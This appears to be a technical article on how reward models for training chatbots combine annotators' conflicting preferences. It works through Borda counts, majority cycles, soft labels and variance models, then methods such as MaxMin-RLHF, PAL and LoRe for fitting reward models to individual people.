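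You can also calculate the Borda count from rankings. With three outputs, each person gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. The table adapts an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues to 100 annotators.

| Annotators | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
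| 10 | C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 120 | 130 | 50 |

B wins, although 60 people prefer A to B and 60 prefer A to C. A pooled reward model trained on these choices would rank B first and give A only a 46% chance of being preferred to B. In the original example, A also has the highest average benefit, because the 60 people who like it value it at 10, while nobody values B at more than 3.

That may not be a mistake, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

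The Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. If A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 120 for A, 70 for B and 110 for C, and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the Borda count and the average benefit rank outputs the same way when each person's departure from the average behaves like random noise that is independent across outputs and equally large for every output. Slips and passing moods might fit this description, but a lasting taste for short summaries does not, because it raises a person's scores for all short summaries and lowers them for long ones.

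Pooling can also combine different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used chatbot data in which some choices favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt wouldn't give away the criterion. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. A single score can therefore blend two standards into one that neither set of instructions asked for, though the experiment doesn't test whether the blend follows the Borda count.

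### The ranking depends on what else people compared

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Shirali and colleagues drop the last assumption. Each output's Borda count then becomes its chance of being preferred to another output drawn from the mixture the developers used, so changing the mixture can change the ranking.

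An appendix by Shirali and colleagues gives an example with two equally large types of user. The first type scores output A at 6 and output B at 1, while the second scores them at 3 and 9. B has the higher average and wins 50.2% of the votes between them. The developers then add output C, which both types score at 2. A beats C 86% of the time, but B beats C only 63% of the time, mostly because the first type scores B below C. The pooled model now ranks A above B, even though both types still give A and B the same scores as before.

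This matters for real datasets such as OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, where the researchers had no systematic plan for choosing the rivals.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to check how often the problem could arise. They estimated a score for each answer within each political group, then calculated Borda counts under different mixtures of rival answers. Changing the mixture could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the comparisons from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

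These figures are suggestive at best, because survey respondents were describing themselves, not choosing between outputs, and the calculation simulated the pairwise choices. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric car. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count and "not at all likely" had the highest average score, but it is unclear what it would mean for a population to benefit from either answer.

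### Majority cycles

Sometimes no set of scores can agree with the majority on every pair of outputs. Suppose a third of people rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Voting theorists call this pattern of preferences a Condorcet cycle.

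A pooled reward model trained on these choices gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, even though each vote is two to one. A model that could pick the majority output on every pair would be 67% accurate. But any ranking of the three outputs goes against the majority on at least one pair, so a model that ranks them by score can be at most 56% accurate.

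Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, some set of scores matches every majority choice if and only if those choices contain no cycle. Bradley–Terry training may still fail to find such scores when they exist. For example, the majority choices of the 100 annotators in the table contain no cycle, and scores that rank A first, B second and C third would match all of them, but training ranks B first.

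It is less clear how common cycles are. When Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three outputs, about 6% produced a cycle. They also prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. They conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences.

This theorem is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random from the same distribution, either with all rankings equally likely or with better outputs more likely to rank near the top. In the second case, the probabilities for each pair follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so one set of scores describes the whole population. The cycles arise by chance because the number of annotators is limited. With a fixed set of outputs of unequal quality, they would disappear as more people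 voted.

A majority cycle can persist in a large population only if tastes differ in a way like those of the three groups above. But a standard result in voting theory rules out majority cycles if people differ only in their ideal summary length and like a summary less the further it is from that length. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found cyclic preferences in real data, but they don't measure how often cycles occur in preference data for AI systems.

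### What records of annotators make possible

Shirali and colleagues ask what developers would need to know to train one system that maximises the average score across types of user. They chose the average partly because it is a weighted sum, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums give the same ranking after, say, 10 is added to all of one type's scores. The ranking should stay the same because the addition changes none of that type's choices.

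Maximising the score of the worst-off type fails this test. Suppose one type scores two outputs at 0 and 3, and another scores them at 2 and 1. The outputs' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the rule picks the second output. If we add 10 to the first type's scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and the rule picks the first output.

The proof covers only rules that rate an output by its own scores, so it does not apply to the Borda count. It also assumes that developers have no evidence other than people's choices. If they could establish a common zero point, perhaps by asking everyone which outputs were acceptable, they could protect the worst-off type after all.

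Anonymous choices can't identify the average, but linking even two choices by the same person helps. In the 60–40 population from earlier, about 47% of people would choose A both times if they judged the same pair twice. If everyone preferred A by 0.143, only 29% would. (Both figures assume people don't remember their first answer.) Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked choices to estimate how much score gaps vary between people, then use that estimate to correct DPO.

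The correction is approximate. For the 60–40 population at its true average gap, the formula gives a variance of about 3, while the true variance is 8.6. Such underestimates may be one reason the team got better results by making the correction stronger than the theory recommends.

With more information, an exact method exists. Suppose one representative of every type judges every pair, and all of them follow the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO will converge on the right system if it uses only the unanimous judgements, with an adjustment for the number of types. This works because the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B depend only on the sum of the score gaps:

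P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the gaps)

We can apply this to the 60–40 population with five representatives, three with a gap of 2 and two with a gap of −4. The gaps add up to −2, so unanimous votes for B are about 7.4 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which correctly points to B. But all five agree in only about one of every 540 votes, and the method discards the rest.

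The team then proves that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three types and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under those conditions, any loss that trains the language model directly and converges on the right answer must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem also assumes that the loss depends on the prompt and outputs only through the probabilities that the old and new systems give them. If people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for unanimous votes fails, and the method may converge on the wrong system.

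Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator with different preferences for response length and trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on their choices. An ordinary pooled reward model ranked pairs in the same order as the true average 89.6% of the time, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous choices. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The simulation repeatedly asked the three types about each pair until they agreed, so it never discarded any pairs. Real annotators would not answer so many times, so the experiment leaves out the method's main drawback, which is having to discard pairs on which they disagree.

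Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method: training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the models' scores, and using the average to relabel the preference data. This uses every judgement and still converges on the right answer, if developers can tell the types apart and learn each one's scores. So even a developer who wants one system for everyone may need reward models that distinguish between people.

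### Predicting people and finding a compromise

Whether one score can predict each person's preferences is a separate question from whether one policy (the probabilities with which a system gives each possible response) can be a fair compromise. One score predicts individuals poorly in the 60–40 population. A model that always predicts A is right 54% of the time, and no pooled model can do better, while a model given each person's group would be right 92% of the time.

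They might still have to share one response, and accurate predictions don't settle which one it should be. The pooled model predicts the vote exactly and ranks A higher, but B gives the greater average benefit. A system could also give each response half the time. Shirali and colleagues call the choice between such rules a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged groups. They also see good reasons to keep a single policy when developers can't tell who is using the system, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

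A compromise can be hard to call wrong, as another example from Shirali and colleagues shows. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, but the pooled model ranks the medium one highest, even though it averages only 1. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Yet every user places some value on the medium summary, while two thirds place none on the long one and two thirds place none on the short one. The medium summary also wins only 50.3% of the vote against each of the others, so developers would need about 100,000 judgements of a pair to detect its lead reliably.

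Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit a single policy can lose in the worst case. They put each person's benefit from an output on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with score gaps β times as large as the differences in benefit. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than a fraction

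(2/β) × (1 − exp(−β)) / (1 + exp(−β))

of the best possible average when there are many outputs, however many people take part. For β = 5, where someone chooses an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 more than 99% of the time, this is 39%.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It replaces scores with a model that predicts the vote between any two outputs, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats. Gölz and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a pooled reward model, the square of that fraction, or 16% for β = 5. This weaker guarantee applies only if training can move the system any distance from its starting point.

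A pooled reward model can do far worse when training has to keep the system close to its starting point, as it usually does. Annotators may have compared outputs A and B almost entirely with a third output, C, that the system hardly ever produces. The scores for A and B then mostly reflect how each did against C, but the system has to choose between A and B. In Gölz and colleagues' example, a tiny group's enthusiasm for B raises its score above A's, although A has a much higher average benefit.

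These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit real systems lose. Nash learning is only sometimes a better compromise. In the three-way cycle, it would give each output a third of the time, so every group would sometimes get its favourite. But if one output beats all the others by majority, and nothing keeps the system near its starting point, Nash learning always chooses that output. In the 60–40 population, it would choose A every time, as the pooled reward model does.

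## How can a shared model record disagreement without knowing the user?

A shared reward model can't give each person their own score, but it could at least distinguish response pairs people disagree about from pairs they agree on. Ordinary reward models don't do this. With a model that did, developers could leave contested pairs out of training, or have a chatbot ask what the user wants before it answers.

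### Contested pairs look like agreed ones

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then recorded how confident each model was on new pairs, meaning the probability it gave to whichever response it scored higher. These are the averages for MultiPref:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every annotator's choice |
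|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |

The models were as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more confident when both sides felt strongly. Training on every choice lowered confidence on all pairs, not just contested ones. On HelpSteer2, however, confidence after training on majority choices was slightly lower for contested pairs, as it should be, at 72.2% compared with 75.1% for agreed pairs.

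Confidence did fall on ties, possibly because tied responses resemble each other, while contested ones often differ in an obvious way, such as length. A model trained to recognize that most people like longer answers will confidently pick the longer one, even if a large minority objects.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could serve as a warning of disagreement. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, a useless warning sign picks out the contested one half the time. The score gap managed 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. (Researchers call this measure AUROC.)

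### Soft labels

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels instead of majority choices. If c is the share of annotators who chose A and d is A's score minus B's, the loss for the pair is

loss = −c × log σ(d) − (1 − c) × log(1 − σ(d))

which is lowest when σ(d) = c. A three-to-one vote therefore aims for a gap of 1.1, while a majority label would treat it exactly like a unanimous vote.

Fang and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels using a small Llama model and MultiPref. On PPE-Preference, a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot responses, the model trained on soft labels correctly predicted 59.3% of choices and the one trained on majority labels 57.1%. The gap was larger in the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, which was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the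 majority-trained model's confidence made its score worse. On RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better response, majority labels gave higher accuracy (75.9% against 71.7%).

Soft labels don't solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. If every pair has the same number of annotators, the soft-label loss equals the average loss over individual votes, so the models in the right-hand column of the table already had nearly the same training signal that soft labels would give. Soft labels record which training pairs divided people, but a model still has to predict from the text which new pairs will divide them.

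Nor can a single gap separate general indifference from an even split between two camps.

### A margin for agreement

Most preference datasets have one judgement per pair, and so no vote shares to train on. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated the missing votes with a language model. Llama-3 70B judged each training pair ten times, with some randomness so that its answers could vary. The team turned the ten answers into a margin:

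m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

The margin is 1 if all ten answers agree, 0.4 for a seven-to-three split and 0 for an even one. It enters the loss as

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

so a pair on which the ten answers agree needs a gap one point wider than an evenly split pair to reach the same loss.

To test the method, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, and barely changed on the 44 with one correct answer. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the correlation rose from 0.468 to 0.585, but that comparison has only 25 pairs, and the correlation fell on two of the other five datasets. The test doesn't show that the predictions match real votes, because the annotators were guessing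 how other people would vote.

The formula is also flawed because it measures how lopsided the ten answers are, but not which response they favour. If a person chose B and all ten answers favour A, the margin is 1, and training pushes B's score up more than it would if the answers had split evenly. Ten answers from one language model are also not equivalent to ten people's opinions, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using language models this way is mixed.

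### A mean and a variance

Another approach replaces the single score with a range of scores. For each response, the reward model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation s, which is larger when people's opinions of that response differ more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 76% of people prefer A.

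Multiplying both means and both standard deviations by ten still gives 76%. Fang and colleagues show that choices alone, however many there are, therefore can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. One scale factor for the whole dataset would do little harm, because the most divisive responses would still have the largest standard deviations. But people only compare responses to the same prompt, so the factor can differ between prompts, and the choices then don't show which prompts have the more divisive responses. The problem is worse with two responses per prompt, because a single vote share has to determine two means and two standard deviations.

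Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are thresholds for judging a response by itself. Suppose the thresholds are −1 ("acceptable") and 1 ("good"), and 69% of people put response X above the first and 31% above the second. On a bell curve, the thresholds must then lie half a standard deviation below and above the mean. The two points between them make up one standard deviation, so X has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If 98% of people put response Y above the first threshold and 2% above the second, the thresholds lie two standard deviations from the mean on each side. Y also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is only 0.5. In general, for thresholds τ₁ and τ₂,

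s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two shares.

Adding anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, but better estimates of disagreement probably did not cause the gain. Fang and colleagues labelled each response low, middle or high using scores from an existing reward model or a version of DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge, rather than asking people whether it passed the thresholds. The anchored models therefore learned from a strong AI judge's ratings of quality, which were not used to train the other models. A fair test would train an ordinary reward model on the same labels. On PPE-Preference, the plain soft-label model trained on MultiPref (59.3%) did better than the version anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58.2%).

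The source of the anchors also changes what the standard deviation means. The proof assumes that each label reflects the same varying opinions that shape people's choices. With one AI label per response, a large standard deviation may show only that the AI judge's score was hard to predict.

Zhang and colleagues set the scale of the scores using how strongly annotators had already said they preferred a response. Their model treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Two pairs of responses can both have an average difference of zero but different amounts of disagreement. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of people should call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should, and 45% should have a strong preference one way or the other. An ordinary reward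 model would give both pairs a difference of zero.

This model picked out the contested pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. That is better than the score gap, but it would still make many mistakes as a filter. It predicted annotators' choices on MultiPref with 66.4% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary reward model's 66.3%. An earlier mean-and-variance model, which Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on which response won, picked out the contested pair 54.9% and 57.3% of the time and was much less accurate at predicting choices.

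### Scores with more than one peak

A bell curve has one peak, so it describes two opposing camps badly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that spreads its probability over the ratings 1 to 9. It takes the probabilities that a language model gives to the nine digits and rescales them to add up to one. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A over B) = sum over ratings k of P(A is rated k) × P(B is rated below k)

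If half of people would rate a response 2 and half would rate it 8, the model can predict a distribution of ratings with a peak at each number. When a developer needs a single score, the model outputs the average, which here is 5.

The training data, however, had only one winner per pair, so it did not record divided opinion. The loss rewards moving the winner's probability towards 9 and the loser's towards 1. A second training method uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to concentrate each response's probability in the matching third of the scale. With both methods, the 32-billion-parameter model's predicted quality levels were well calibrated, with an average error of 5.2%, but this test compared them with a correct level for each response, not with people's votes. Replacing the loss with the Bradley–Terry one lowered benchmark scores by 1.1% to 2.1%, so the ordinal form helps a little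 in choosing the better response. It remains untested whether the model's peaks correspond to real groups of people with different opinions.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar model on real disagreement. They trained it on all the individual annotators' 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2, and treated a response as divisive if the model predicted both 1s and 5s. This identified the contested pair 64.8% of the time, their best result on that dataset. The model was slightly worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting choices.

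Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, removed the fixed scale. Their model refines random noise into a score, as an image generator refines noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores whose distribution can take any shape. The scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of HelpSteer2 responses whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. The trend is in the right direction, but 37.6% is a high false-alarm rate for responses on which people largely agreed.

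All these models describe opinions of one response at a time, and most assume that a person's opinion of A tells you nothing about their opinion of B. Suppose A and B are near-identical detailed summaries, each rated 8 by half of people and 2 by the rest. The ordinal formula gives A a 25% chance of a clear win and B the same, as if people who love one often hate the other. In reality the same people would like both. (Zhang and colleagues allow for this during training by treating opinions of two responses as more alike when more annotators call them tied.)

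### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble of reward models can preserve such patterns because each member scores every response by its own consistent standard. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes how to build one from vote shares, without annotator IDs. The first model fits the vote shares. Each later model fits the ensemble's remaining errors, and the method then adjusts the members' weights. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, members with about 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

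Ensembles of two to four models often matched the votes better than any single model that always picks one response in each pair. That is an easy standard to beat, since an ordinary reward model can also predict a split vote, such as 70% to 30%. More usefully, the ensemble members rank responses differently, so developers could train a separate chatbot on each and let users choose between them. Members trained on Reddit summaries were the most alike. There was less disagreement to learn from those pairs, since an average of 84% of annotators sided with the majority.

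Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used annotator IDs to find groups. They begin with a chosen number of reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then retrain each model on its own annotators and repeat both steps until the groups settle. Reinforcement learning follows, with a single system as the result. At each step, the method finds the group whose expected reward is lowest and adjusts the system to raise it. The objective is to find the policy with the largest value of

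(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting system)

The disagreement in the experiments was artificial, because GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following one of two instructions about what to prefer. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model trained on both predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 71.6% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than random guessing. The grouping method sorted all 60 simulated annotators correctly after four rounds, but real people are unlikely to fall into such clear groups.

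GPT-4 then compared the tuned systems' answers with those of the original model. The MaxMin system won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A system trained on pooled choices with a ten-to-one majority won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the MaxMin system seems to have been trained on equally sized groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the pooled system trained on equally sized groups, which won 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, the eight-point gap by the second group's standard could be chance.

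In a separate experiment with film reviews, most simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. The MaxMin system learned to write short, positive reviews, which could satisfy both groups. The choice of objective matters more when no single output can satisfy everyone.

### The average or the worst-off group?

Suppose 80 specialists and 20 newcomers will share one summary. Specialists score a technical summary at 8 and a plain one at 6, while newcomers score them at 1 and 5. The technical summary has the higher average, 6.6 against 5.8. But its lowest group score is 1, against 5 for the plain summary, so the plain one is better under the MaxMin objective.

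Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, place these two rules on a single scale, controlled by a number α:

combined score = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × each person's score))

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. Large negative values of α give almost all the weight to the lowest score, and large positive values give it to the highest.

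| α | Technical | Plain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +∞ (highest score) | 8 | 6 | Technical |
| 0 (average) | 6.6 | 5.8 | Technical |
| −0.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 | Technical |
| −1 | 2.6 | 5.7 | Plain |
| Towards −∞ (lowest score) | 1 | 5 | Plain |

The choice changes at an α of about −0.17, and preference data can't determine which side of that value is fair. The MaxMin rule also ignores group size, so it would choose the plain summary even if there were only one newcomer among a thousand specialists. Like any rule that uses only the lowest score, it depends on each group's zero point, which can't be inferred from choices.

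Rules that protect the worst-off can also reward exaggeration. Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators divide their support between two answers. One annotator's true opinion is 60–40 in favour of the first answer, and everyone else's is 20–80. A rule that takes the lowest support any annotator gives each answer gets 20 and 40, which it rescales to 33–67. If the lone annotator claims 87–13 instead, the lowest figures become 20 and about 13, which rescale to the 60–40 that annotator wanted, however many people disagree.

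One way to remove the incentive to lie is to charge annotators for their influence. The rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's stated opinions. Each annotator then pays the amount by which including their opinion increases the result's total distance from the others' opinions. The distance between an annotator's true opinion and the result, plus this charge, equals the whole group's total distance minus an amount the annotator can't affect. An honest answer makes the rule minimise that total, so the annotator can't gain by lying.

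The proof assumes that annotators care about the final system and that someone can charge them, which Park and colleagues suggest doing through taxes or reduced payments. Hired workers may care more about their wages than about the chatbot, in which case careless answers are a bigger worry than strategic ones. The team also did not test the charge on people. Their experiment with the α rule combined scores for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than the preferences of different groups, and they published only sample outputs.

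### Knowing the split but not the side

The accuracy ceiling for pooled models applies to every shared score described here, whether it comes with a margin, a variance or several peaks. A developer can use a forecast of disagreement to decide when to ask a question or show two answers, but not to choose which answer to show a particular person.

Vote shares don't show whether a person's choice in one comparison would help predict their choice in another. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two summaries, and 60% prefer the more formal of two emails. The same people might make up both majorities, in which case you could predict someone's choice of email from their choice of summary. But with the same vote shares, only 36% of people could belong to both majorities, and then knowing the first choice wouldn't help you predict the second. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*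 notes that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same shares, so an ensemble that matches the votes perfectly may contain no member that resembles a real person.

MaxMin-RLHF captures more of the disagreement because it links each annotator's choices, but its finished system still uses the same policy to answer everyone. To use the group reward models for a new user, a developer would need some of that person's own choices to work out which group they belong to.

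## How do per-person reward models work?

A per-person reward model can give the same output different scores for different people. Training a separate model for each person would take far more choices than most people make. PRISM's participants usually had six conversations each, while OpenAI's summary model learned from nearly 65,000 comparisons. Researchers therefore fit most of the model to everybody's choices and only a few numbers to each person's. The methods differ in how the model uses those numbers and how it gets them for a new person.

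### Shared features and personal weights

In the simplest version, the shared part of the model rates each output on several features, and the personal numbers are weights for how much a person cares about each feature. The person's score for an output is the sum of its feature ratings, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

Suppose the features are detail and brevity. Summary A rates 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for brevity, while summary B rates 0.4 and 0.8. A is ahead by 0.5 on detail and behind by 0.6 on brevity. For someone with a weight of 2 on detail and 0.5 on brevity, the score gap is

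2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

and the Bradley–Terry model gives a 67% chance that they choose A. For someone with the opposite weights, 0.5 and 2, the gap is −0.95 and the chance is 28%. Averaging the two people's weights gives 1.25 for each feature and a 47% chance of choosing A, which is close to a coin toss and describes neither person. If half the population is of each type, a pooled model that always predicts B is right 53% of the time. A model that knows each person's weights is right 69% of the time.

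The model can learn a new user's weights from their choices. Suppose the user starts with the average weights and chooses A. Training raises their weight on detail and lowers their weight on brevity, because A is more detailed and less brief. One training step of size 1 changes the weights to about 1.52 for detail and 0.93 for brevity, which raises the predicted chance that they would choose A again from 47% to 55%.

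However, a few choices leave much about a person's weights undetermined. Someone with weights of 3.2 and 1.5 would also choose A over B 67% of the time, so no number of choices between these two summaries could distinguish them from the person with weights of 2 and 0.5. The model would need a pair that differs in some other way. A few choices can also make the weights too large. If a new user has made only one choice, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, until the model is certain of what they will choose next. Every method below needs a way to limit the influence of a few choices.

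Real models don't have features called "detail" and "brevity". Training finds whatever features best explain people's choices, and they may have no simple name.

### A vector for each known user

Li and colleagues call their method P-RLHF, for personalised RLHF. It gives each user a vector, which is a list of numbers that the model learns along with everything else:

user's vector = e₀ + o_u

The shared vector e₀ represents what users have in common, and the offset o_u represents how user u differs. In another version, each user's vector is a weighted mixture of the same few vectors (five in the experiments), so users with similar tastes can have similar weights.

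The vector can enter the reward model in two ways. In their experiments, Li and colleagues placed it before the text, like an extra word, so it could affect how the model processed everything that followed. Researchers call this a soft prompt. The vector can also serve as the model's final layer, where its entries act as weights on the features that the earlier layers produce, just as in the detail and brevity example.

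Training uses every choice twice, once with the user's own vector and once with e₀ alone:

loss = −average of [α × log σ(gap with the user's vector) + (1 − α) × log σ(gap with e₀)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the personal predictions count in training relative to the shared ones. With α = 1, the model learns only from the personal predictions. With α = 0.5, both count equally, which makes the offsets less likely to capture what e₀ could explain for everyone.

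The generic term also matters for new users, because P-RLHF gives them only e₀. With α = 1, the model is never trained on e₀ alone, so it isn't trained to predict the choices of unknown users. Even with a well-trained e₀, all new users get the same scores, so the method personalises only for people whose choices were in the training data, unless developers add a step that learns an offset for each new user.

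### Ideal points mixed from prototypes

PAL, a method that Chen and colleagues developed for text and images, starts from an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point and tends to prefer whichever of two options is closer to it. Someone whose ideal summary is 50 words long would prefer 60 words to 30, and 60 words to 200. A single weight on length can't represent both preferences, because any weight that favors 60 words over 30 also favors 200 over 60.

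In practice, nobody knows which distances matter to people, so PAL learns a function f that maps outputs to a space where distance reflects preference. In the version called PAL-A, user i's score is

score = ‖f(output, prompt) − f(aᵢ)‖²

This score is the squared distance from the user's ideal point aᵢ, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues note that it is a cost rather than a reward.

Learning a separate ideal point for each person would take many choices. PAL instead learns K shared points, called prototypes, and places each person somewhere among them:

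aᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If the prototypes are ideal lengths of 20 and 60 words, someone with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal length of 50 words.

In PAL-B, a user's ideal depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants detailed answers about medicine and brief ones about football. Each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into a direction, and the user's weights combine these directions into one. The score measures how closely the output lines up with that combined direction.

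Training begins with random prototypes and weights. For each batch of choices, the model computes the users' ideal points or directions and predicts their choices. Training then adjusts f, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the loss. In the smaller models, f is a two-layer network on top of an existing model that stays fixed, so for images PAL-B has only about 6 million parameters to train, compared with almost a billion in PickScore.

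When a new user arrives, the developers freeze f and the prototypes and learn only the K weights for that user from the user's choices. Before the user has made any choices, the model can use the average of the known users' weights.

The limits on the weights stop a few choices from pushing the ideal point too far, but also restrict whom PAL can represent. With prototypes at 20 and 60 words, no mixture can produce an ideal length of 100 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't work for new users who fall outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding prototypes as users arrive.

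### Reward features learned from everyone

PAL is close to the weighted-features model, because subtracting two squared distances from the same ideal point cancels the part that depends only on that point. This leaves a shared score for each output and a personal part, which is a weighted sum of features if f is linear. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out that PAL-B is a weighted sum of shared scores, so it is a special case of their method.

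LoRe and the reward-feature model, which Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developed at Google DeepMind, both use the weighted sum directly:

score for user h = w₁φ₁(prompt, output) + w₂φ₂(prompt, output) + … + w_d φ_d(prompt, output)

Barreto and colleagues built a per-person reward model by replacing the single number that a standard reward model outputs with d numbers, the features φ. They trained the features and the annotators' weights together, with the usual loss. For a new user, they froze the features and fitted only the weights. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

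The features have to come from training that distinguishes between people. Barreto and colleagues also trained a pooled reward model and refitted its last layer for each new user, which changes the same kind of weights, but this did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged. The detail and brevity example suggests why. If half of people want detail and half want brevity, the two features nearly cancel in the pooled score, so pooled training does little to keep them separate, and refitting the weights for a new user can't recover a distinction missing from the features.

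LoRe grew out of recommendation systems, which predict how someone would rate a film from their other ratings and from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Those systems can learn a separate set of numbers for each film, but there are far too many possible responses to do that for each one, so LoRe computes the numbers from the response's text. Its training loss averages over each user's choices before adding up the users, so someone who made 2,000 choices counts no more than someone who made 50. This avoids the problem in the Reddit data, where a few busy annotators have most of the influence on a pooled model.

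In LoRe, as in PAL, a person's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If one feature rewards long answers, the model needs another that rewards short ones to represent someone who dislikes long answers. Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, so a single feature can represent both people who like long answers and people who dislike them. This is more flexible, but it puts fewer limits on how far a few choices can move a person's weights.

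Developers can also add features of their own to the learned ones, such as a measure of safety or factual accuracy.

### Inferring taste from past choices

The methods described so far learn something new for each person, either during training or when that person arrives. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network, called an encoder, to turn someone's past choices into a vector z that describes their taste. The reward model takes z as an extra input.

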